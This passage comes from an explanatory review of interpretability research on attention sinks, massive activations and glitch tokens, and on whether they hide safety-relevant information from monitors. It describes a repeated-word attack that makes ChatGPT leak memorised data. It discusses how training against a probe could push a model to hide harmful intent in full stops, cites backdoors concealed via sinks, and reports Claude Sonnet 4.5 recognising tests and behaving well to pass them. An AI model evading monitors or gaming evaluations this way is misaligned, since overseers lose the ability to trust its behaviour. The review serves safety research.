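It also leaves alone the amount of attention a sink receives. The opening marker's value vector is constant, but its share of a head's attention depends on the attending token. Each head can therefore write one varying number per token along a fixed direction.

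The attention that tokens receive can help predict whether a model's answer is false. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* introduces SinkProbe, a classifier that computes the average attention each token receives in each head and keeps only the highest few averages. A logistic regression, trained on answers labelled as correct or false, combines these averages into a score. The researchers tested SinkProbe on four models with 3 to 12 billion weights and seven sets of questions. The chance that a random false answer scored higher than a random correct one was between 0.76 and 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

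The token with the highest average in a head is nearly always in the prompt, and is typically the opening marker. That average alone gives the classifier a strong signal. Adding the next few sinks, which are more often in the model's own answer, improves it further.

SinkProbe did better than six other attention-based detectors in 23 of 28 comparisons, but usually by less than 2 per cent. The close results aren't surprising, because one of the other detectors uses the same averages as SinkProbe, minus each token's attention to itself.

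This is a correlation, and the paper warns against reading it as a cause. Answer length could explain part of it. If false answers to mathematics problems tend to be longer than correct ones, the average attention on a token will differ for that reason alone.

The result is evidence against concealment, since a simple classifier can read the signal. Developers may still leave it out of monitors, because efficient attention software never stores the full table of attention weights. SinkProbe would need special code to run without much extra computation. A developer who left sinks out to save computing time would miss the signal, but could recover it by spending that time.

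### Later sinks and the content beneath the spikes

Sinks at later tokens are better candidates for carrying information, because they can take in the text before them. Zhang and colleagues could read from their tags whether a statement was true. Some of the disagreement here is about the definition of a sink, because Su and colleagues don't count an informative token as one, however much attention it receives. A monitor that skips full stops would miss any information they carry, whether or not they are called sinks.

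But a tag would be an odd way to hide information, because it spreads to ordinary tokens, where probes are normally applied. A monitor that skipped the full stop could still find the copies. Any information a sink holds must reach other tokens before it can change what the model writes, because the model predicts each new token from the vector of the latest one. A sink can therefore hide information from a monitor only in the layers before it passes that information on.

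The ordinary content of a token with massive activations could more plausibly be called hidden, because normalisation nearly erases it. But the content is still in the residual stream, and in Llama 2 7B it returns to full strength once block 62 of 64 has cancelled the massive activations. After that, only the last layer's attention block can pass it on to other tokens. This channel is possible but narrow, and it can't carry anything about the user's request if the token is the opening marker.

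"Content beneath the spikes" can also mean everything outside the dominant direction, at all tokens. Across the models Delisle and Tan tested, SAEs missed 12 to 33 per cent of this content. The missed part could include something relevant to safety.

Delisle and Tan's correction for the anomaly closed only a small part of that gap in most models, so most of the missing content would be missing even without the anomaly. This content includes nearly everything that distinguishes one ordinary token from another, and trained probes can read it easily. The danger is that a developer will rely on the SAE's headline score without using a second tool.

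### Harmful fine-tuning

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's safety training. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, looked for a connection between this and attention sinks. They used two sets of examples, both with harmful requests. In one set the answers comply, and in the other they refuse. For each head $h$, the researchers measured the average attention $\alpha_h$ that the main sink receives from the other tokens, and took the difference:

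$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful answers}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusals}).$$

A head's sink divergence is the difference between the share of attention it gives the sink on harmful answers and the share it gives on refusals. If those shares are 62 per cent and 58 per cent, the divergence is 0.04.

About half the heads in Llama 3 8B have a positive divergence and half a negative one. The researchers fine-tuned the model with Lisa, an existing defence. As they raised the harmful share of the training data from zero to half, the number of heads with positive divergence rose from 553 to 580 and the model became more harmful.

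Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, so the shift involves a net 2.6 per cent of them. The split would also be almost even if many of the differences were small and more or less random in sign. Harmful answers are probably longer than refusals, which would affect average attention regardless of their content.

The researchers also disabled heads by setting their outputs to zero. According to their heading, caption and hypothesis, disabling heads with positive divergence made the model less harmful. In one sentence of the same passage they report the opposite, apparently by mistake, since the conclusion they draw from it fits the heading. They give no figures in the passage for the size of the effect.

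If the heading is right, this is evidence that the heads affect how harmful the model is. Disabling heads from the other group made the model more harmful, and general damage would be unlikely to push harmfulness in opposite directions. But zeroing a head removes everything it contributes, including what it takes from ordinary tokens, so the experiment can't show that the sinks matter. Testing that would require changing only the attention going to the sink.

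The defence that Liu and colleagues built on this result is more impressive than the evidence behind it. It adds a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss $f(w)$:

$$f(w) + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h}\max(0,\,d_h),$$

where $H$ is the number of heads and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A head pays nothing if it attends to the sink less on harmful answers than on refusals. In the main tests, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful and the rest school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of answers to new harmful requests that a classifier judged unsafe. The last column is for a variant that penalises differences in the length of a head's output and ignores sinks.

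| Model | No defence | Best earlier defence | Sink penalty | Output-length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.6 | 14.8 | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.3 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3 | 17.2 | 11.3 | not tested |

The sink penalty also did well on two other collections of harmful requests. With the penalty, Llama 3 8B solved 68.5 per cent of the mathematics problems, compared with 64.7 per cent without a defence.

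The last column is the main reason to doubt that sinks are what matters. Output length and sink divergence put 508 of the heads, about half, in different groups. Yet in Llama 3 8B, penalising output length worked almost as well as penalising sink divergence. It seems that many measures of how differently a model processes harmful answers and refusals would make useful penalties, including the sink. The sink penalty had a clearer advantage in Gemma 2 9B, though.

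Two other results fit badly with the idea that the penalty works by stopping heads from learning harmful patterns. When the fine-tuning data contained no harmful examples, heads had no such patterns to learn from it, but the penalty still reduced unsafe answers from 15.1 to 5.5 per cent. Raising $\lambda$ from 300 to 500 nearly doubled unsafe answers in Qwen2.5 14B, from 11.3 to 22.2 per cent. If positive divergence were causing the unsafe answers, suppressing it more strongly shouldn't have increased them.

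*Surgery* offers a correlation between sinks and harmful output, some evidence that certain heads cause that output, and a defence that works for unclear reasons. None of this involves concealment, since the harmful behaviour was visible in the models' answers, where the researchers measured it.

### Repeated words and leaked text

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues reported that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word could make it depart from its instructions and output memorised training data. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the departure to the circuit that creates attention sinks, which is the best evidence that a sink mechanism can cause a failure.

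In Llama 2 7B, the first attention layer marks the first token, which can attend only to itself, as different from the rest. A long run of one word produces nearly the same situation. Let $v_x$ be the value vector of the repeated word, and let the tokens before the run receive a total share $\varepsilon$ of a head's attention. The head's output for the last repetition is

$$o = (1-\varepsilon)\,v_x + \varepsilon\,\bar v ,$$

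where $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the earlier tokens' values. All the repetitions have the same value vector in this layer because Llama applies position information only to queries and keys.

As the run gets longer, $\varepsilon$ shrinks. If five earlier tokens each have a score 3 higher than the repeated word, they together receive 9 per cent of the attention after 1,000 repetitions and 1 per cent after 10,000. The output approaches $v_x$, which is what the head would produce for that word alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove that the same convergence holds for the whole network as the number of repetitions grows without limit.

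The marked token then activates intermediate entry 7890 in the second layer's feed-forward block, the same entry that other teams found by studying massive activations and super weights. Because the repetitions look like first tokens, they also activate this entry, develop very long vectors and draw the attention that normally goes to the first token. The effect took about 450 repetitions in the original Llama 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Each model produces it through its own one or two entries.

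Two interventions test the account. Setting these entries to zero shortened the vectors of both the opening marker and the repeated words, so the same entries lengthen both. The researchers also wrote a patch that copies the entry's value at the second token, which is normally not a sink, to all later tokens. In their examples, the patched model no longer drifted away from the repeated word. This is good evidence of cause, although they didn't measure how often the patch works. Some words, such as "dust", never became sinks in Llama 2 7B however often they were repeated.

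The patch had little effect on five standard benchmarks. Scores for Llama 2 7B changed by between −0.18 and +0.97 points, while Mistral 7B lost between 0.48 and 1.11 points on every test. In Llama 2 7B, the patch should also weaken the massive activations at the first full stop. When a text begins with an opening marker, these are the model's only massive activations that could vary with the text, and the model seems to perform well enough when they are weaker.

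The connection with leaked training data is much weaker. Yona and colleagues say it "remains unclear" how sinks lead to leakage. Their main example comes from Pythia-12B, whose training data is public. After 50 repetitions of "as", the model described the steps of 3D printing in words that resemble a website in its training data. The output paraphrases common knowledge, which a model could produce without memorising that page. They also located the circuit in four other models, all of which needed far more than 50 repetitions.

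Not all drifting output is leaked text. After many repetitions of "poem", the original Llama 7B wrote a few sentences about the United States in the nineteenth century and then kept repeating them. One plausible link to leakage is that when the latest token looks like the start of a text, the model begins a new document, which it sometimes recites from memory. Testing this would require measuring how often memorised passages appear with and without the patch.

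Any user can exploit the weakness by typing a word many times. Yona and colleagues also found inputs without exact repetition that trigger the same circuit in Llama 2 7B, so a filter for repeated words would not be enough. But the failure does not hide anything, since the output is visibly wrong and inspecting the sink circuit led to the patch.

### Glitch tokens

Glitch tokens also cause failures that anyone can trigger, and Tang and colleagues' repairs confirm that the vocabulary entries are the cause. The usual result, such as a misread name, makes a model unreliable but not dangerous. A misreading could affect safety if the word were part of a safety instruction, or if a second model monitoring the conversation misread it too. A monitor with the same vocabulary and similar training data would be more likely to make the same mistake.

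Ordinary testing can easily miss the failures that glitch tokens cause, because hardly any test prompts contain those tokens. But Land and Bartolo's method finds most of the seriously under-trained tokens from the weights alone, so glitch tokens are among the easiest faults to find by looking inside a model.

### Whether training would hide anything there

Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting text, not for avoiding inspection, but it can still produce important mechanisms that an inspection tool misses. The logit lens, for example, applies a model's output matrix to its intermediate vectors to show which words the model would predict at that stage. It shows almost nothing about directions that the output matrix shrinks. Cancedda searched those directions because a model might use them to store information about the whole text without disturbing its next prediction, and found the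 mechanism behind attention sinks.

This is the closest anyone has come to a search for naturally hidden information, and it supports part of the argument, because training did put something the model depends on where a tool couldn't detect it. But that something was a mechanism for managing attention, with no apparent connection to harmful behaviour. Finding this use for these directions doesn't rule out other uses.

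Researchers who look for safety-relevant behaviour tend to find it in parts of the model that existing methods can study. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), for example, traces the recognition of harmful requests to attention blocks and the writing of refusals to feed-forward blocks, and uses causal interventions to test the link between them. The result doesn't rule out a role for sinks in recognition, because an attention block's output includes whatever its heads take from sinks.

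An attacker has a reason to hide behaviour in a model, and that reason is absent in ordinary training. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) has already used attention sinks to conceal planted behaviour. None of the studies of these anomalies shows concealment arising without an attacker, but few tested for it, so this is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

A developer could accidentally create the missing pressure to hide information by training a model against its own monitor. Suppose training penalises the model whenever a probe that skips full stops detects harmful intent. The penalty falls equally whether the model loses the intent or keeps a trace of it only in the full stops. Even then, the information would have to reach other tokens in time to shape the answer, so a second probe on later layers that was not used in training might catch it.

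## How much ignorance the anomalies reveal

Even if the anomalies hide nothing dangerous, they might show how little anyone knows about language models. The anomalies are enormous, and most models have some of them. Yet nobody predicted them, and years after finding them, researchers still explain them in conflicting ways. If something so conspicuous is this poorly understood, these models probably contain a great deal else that nobody understands.

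Transformers are very likely poorly understood, but the anomalies are weaker evidence of this than they seem, and the best evidence is unrelated to them.

### Large, widespread and unpredicted

No one disputes that the anomalies are large, and Su and colleagues describe attention sinks as a persistent problem across many kinds of transformer. But counting the affected models exaggerates the number of separate surprises. Sun, Canziani and colleagues point out that Llama's design strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. A first-token sink in thirty models that share a recipe would be closer to one puzzling fact than to thirty.

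Nobody predicted these anomalies. Engineers found sinks while trying to save memory, and outlier dimensions while trying to compress models. Theory even gave a reason not to expect outlier dimensions, because the residual stream has almost no preferred axes by design. Still, people can fail to predict something simply because they never considered the question. Ran-Milo's proof that one task forces a softmax head to have a sink uses only properties of attention that the original transformer already had in 2017. Someone could in principle have proved it then, though the idea for the task came from studying a head in a much later model.

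Several teams agree on where massive activations come from in Llama 2 7B, down to individual weights. Yet Mao and colleagues introduce their work by saying that how a token develops massive activations "remains poorly understood", even though the formula they propose is close to the one they criticise. The explanations conflict much more over what the anomalies do for a model and why training produces them.

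### Quirks of the design

There is a good case that the anomalies reveal very little ignorance. Each results at least partly from an ordinary engineering choice. Softmax weights have to sum to one, pre-norm lets large values accumulate, Adam treats each coordinate separately, and developers build a tokeniser on one collection of text and train the model on another. Changing the choice often removes the anomaly with little or no loss of performance. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that attention sinks and massive activations coincide because of "incidental architectural interactions rather than a functional necessity".

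Some of the tracing is also very precise. Mao and colleagues scored all 2,048 input coordinates of the feed-forward block that produces massive activations in Llama 3.2 1B, using only the block's weights. The score measures how much the block's response to a large value at a coordinate depends on a single column of its output matrix. The highest possible score is 9.011, and the average was 2.908. Coordinate 894, which they had already identified from the model's activations, scored highest, at 9.009.

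Most importantly, a numerical quirk reveals little about how a model reasons or what it aims at. The massive activation at an opening marker is the same whether the user asks for a recipe or a virus. Someone could know exactly why coordinate 1415 is so large there without knowing how the model adds two numbers or whether it would deceive anyone. Researchers could also, in principle, understand a model's reasoning well and still be puzzled by its attention sinks.

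This is a convincing answer to anyone who would infer hidden aims from a large number, but it gives no reassurance about the rest of the model. If the anomalies have so little to do with reasoning, explaining them adds little to our understanding of how models reason.

### What a search for large things finds

Researchers found the anomalies because they are large or break things. Suppose a model contains 1,000 mechanisms, ten of them big enough to stand out in a plot, and researchers explain nine of those ten. They still might not be able to explain nine tenths of the other 990. People who worry about small or distributed mechanisms are therefore right to object when someone cites the progress on attention sinks as a reason for confidence.

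But this point also weakens the original inference, which starts from the same unrepresentative ten. That inference assumes that if researchers can't explain the largest things in a model, they must be even further from explaining the small ones. Size makes a mechanism and the parts that produce it easier to find, but does much less to show what the mechanism is for. A small feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge is easier to interpret than a huge constant, because people already have a concept that fits the feature.

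How much a search can miss depends on how it is done. When Kaul and colleagues rotated the optimiser's axes, the large coordinates disappeared, but a component shared by all tokens may have remained, spread too thinly across the coordinates for a search for outliers to find. A search for glitch tokens can miss less because a vocabulary is a finite list. Land and Bartolo could test every eligible entry in OLMo's vocabulary and report a rate.

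There is some direct evidence that researchers tend to explain the parts of a network that are easiest to isolate. *AlgZoo* (January 2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, describes a network with 432 weights that reads ten numbers one at a time and has to give the position of the second largest. After each number it updates 16 internal values, or neurons. ARC worked out what five of them do. One holds roughly the largest number so far, not counting the latest, and others compare the latest number with the largest of a set of numbers that leaves one out. This helps because, once the largest number is left out, the second largest is the largest of the rest. The five neurons receive hardly any input from the other eleven, so ARC could study them separately. Most of the eleven have denser connections, and ARC couldn't explain them.

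OpenAI's work on sparse models, which it trains to use few connections, has a similar limitation. Leo Gao, one of the researchers involved, wrote in a December 2025 post, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, that neurons chosen at random from the whole model are generally not nearly as interpretable as those in the circuits the team isolates.

ARC's network is better evidence of general ignorance than any of the anomalies. Its makers still understand only part of it, even though it is about 15 million times smaller than Llama 2 7B and has no attention heads, so it can't have attention sinks.

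### Predicting an anomaly in a new design

Whether anyone understands a model depends on how understanding is tested. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, says there are no accepted measures of how faithful, complete or useful an explanation is. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and about a dozen other organisations judge understanding by whether it lets us predict what a model will do or achieve practical goals with it. This standard suits the anomalies well, because a good explanation of an anomaly should let us predict which new designs will have it.

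Ran-Milo's theorems pass this test for a toy task. They imply that a softmax model needs a sink to solve the task and a ReLU model doesn't, and the small models that Ran-Milo trained matched both predictions.

Explanations drawn from finished models have done worse. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations to feed-forward blocks that, in effect, square part of their input. Massive activations still appeared when the team trained a model with purely linear blocks, although the explanation suggests that blocks that can't square anything won't produce them. The model's largest activation was 688 and 58.9 per cent of its heads had a sink, although perplexity rose from 10.1 to 12.5. The large values had built up gradually over several layers. The explanation correctly described how the original model produced them, but it didn't show which part of the design was responsible.

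The sink in GPT-2 is an even clearer example. Each attention head in GPT-2 adds a learned constant $b_Q$ to every query, so the score for token $j$ includes the term

$$b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j),$$

where $x_j$ is that token's vector. This term is the same whichever token is attending. According to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, it is unusually large for the first token. The first feed-forward block turns the vector that marks position 1 into a few very large coordinates, and these are the coordinates that count most in the formula above. To test this, the researchers altered one part at a time while the model read 300 excerpts of ordinary language, mathematics and code.

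| Change | Average attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Query constant set to zero | 25.1% |
| First position's vector replaced with the second's | 1.7% |
| First token's own embedding set to zero | 56.1% |
| Three key-matrix columns set to zero, at the largest coordinates | 36.7% |
| Three random key-matrix columns set to zero | 56.3% |

This careful work establishes that these parts cause the sink in GPT-2. But Llama has neither the query constants nor the learned position vectors, and its sinks are at least as strong. Someone who knew only GPT-2's circuit might have predicted that Llama would have no sink. The researchers conclude that a remedy designed for one architecture may not work in another.

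### Removing an anomaly, and other practical goals

Removing an anomaly without harming the model is a less demanding test, which gated attention passes. Capping the residual stream at 100 fails because it removes large values without replacing them, and training diverges.

Being able to remove attention sinks doesn't prove that researchers understand them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues found the best gate by trying many positions and variants, and researchers still disagree about what sinks do in the models that have them.

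Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a practical success that had nothing to do with the anomalies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 per cent of the time on Anthropic's existing tests for misaligned behaviour, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with recognising tests, then subtracted that direction from the model's internal vectors. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The DeepMind team notes that the method worked even though the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was going on inside the model.

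The meaning of the 8 per cent is less certain. The DeepMind team says a core difficulty in this kind of work is ruling out side effects of the intervention. Subtracting a direction could make a model behave worse for reasons unrelated to whether it recognises a test, much as zeroing a massive activation can do damage by enlarging all the other activations.

### Forecasting behaviour from the inside

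ARC sets the strictest test for explaining a trained network, which is to work out how well the network performs by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. ARC managed this for a network with ten weights that reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and picks the smaller. The network's choice depends on the sign of $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive coefficients whose values depend on which region of the plane the inputs fall in. If the two coefficients were always equal, the network would never be wrong.

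From the weights, ARC showed that the coefficients can cause errors only in two regions, where they agree to within about one part in 2,048. In those regions, the network changes its answer along the line $a_0x_0 = a_1x_1$ instead of $x_0 = x_1$. The angle between the two lines is about 1/4,096 of a radian. There is one such wedge on each side of the origin, so the network errs over a total angle of about 1/2,048. The test inputs are random and equally likely to lie in any direction, so the predicted error rate is

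$$\frac{1}{2\pi\times 2{,}048}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This is very close to the measured rate, and getting such a precise figure by trial would have taken tens of thousands of examples.

ARC also measures, in bits, how much luck an explanation leaves unexplained, where one bit is the surprise of a coin toss. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights accounts for 14 bits, and comparing the coefficients accounts for another 26, mostly because they agree so closely. ARC thinks training plausibly had to do about that much selection, 40 bits in total, so it counts the network as fully understood. It is also fairly confident about a network with 32 weights, but not about the one with 432, which is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC can't derive an adequate estimate of that accuracy from the weights. For most of its larger models, ARC would consider even matching the efficiency of testing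 on random inputs a major breakthrough.

This is a demanding standard, and researchers can fail to meet it while still understanding something about a network. ARC learned enough from the five neurons to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But this didn't explain how the trained network does the task. Language models can easily do tasks like this one, so a full explanation of a language model would presumably have to cover how it does them.

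For large models, researchers can only forecast particular effects. The DeepMind team gives the example of refusal. If a single direction in a model's internal vectors controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply, and in several open chat models it does. The team reports that it also expected probes built on the features of a sparse autoencoder to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of data, because the features were more interpretable, but they mostly didn't.

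### What researchers say

Most interpretability researchers agree that large models are poorly understood, but they don't base this on sinks or outliers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He said Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he suspected that even a small model contains a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent of them, although the billion is a guess.

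Amodei also compares AI models with economies and snowflakes, which people understand in principle but not in detail. The comparison fits attention sinks. The general reason softmax encourages them is fairly clear, but researchers have to work out the circuit that produces them again for each architecture.

The errors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a more concrete sign of how much researchers don't yet understand. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 in which researchers replaced some of the model's internal vectors with an SAE's reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The errors also have structure, so they aren't just random noise. Google DeepMind's team, which spent much of 2024 on SAEs, says the error "shows no signs of going away". Massive activations can inflate an SAE's score, but correcting for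 them closes only a small part of the gap in most models.

The DeepMind team considers near-complete reverse-engineering "far out of reach". Besides SAE errors, it mentions that models represent many concepts with the same neurons and now work through long chains of steps and calls to other software. It also mentions self-repair, where other parts of a model compensate for one that researchers remove, which makes ablation results misleading.

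Researchers disagree more about whether safety requires full understanding. The DeepMind team thinks it doesn't, and now judges its work by results on practical tasks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, in July 2025 that he had come to favour probes because they are simple and they work. In the summary by Wiblin, the interviewer, detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should be enough to "muddle through" if developers also use other methods. Amodei's target is also practical, and falls well short of explaining everything in a model. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

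Gao argues for continuing to aim at full understanding, because future systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, and developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail. Gao says there has been real progress. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour took more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. In the new sparse models, half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. But researchers have to train these models specially, and OpenAI itself calls the approach "a very ambitious bet" in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Gao also concedes that every existing method scores zero by the strictest measures proposed.

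One reply to Gao's post is that full understanding is impossible even in principle. Models absorb much of the world's detail, more than a person can hold in mind. Looking up only the parts relevant to a question wouldn't be enough, because a hidden structure elsewhere in the model could make the answer wrong. This is a strong objection to certainty about a whole model, but a much weaker one to explaining individual mechanisms well enough to know when they will change.

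The history of attention sinks partly supports both sides. StreamingLLM worked well before anyone agreed on what sinks do, but its rule of keeping the first four tokens doesn't protect a sink that forms later in the text.
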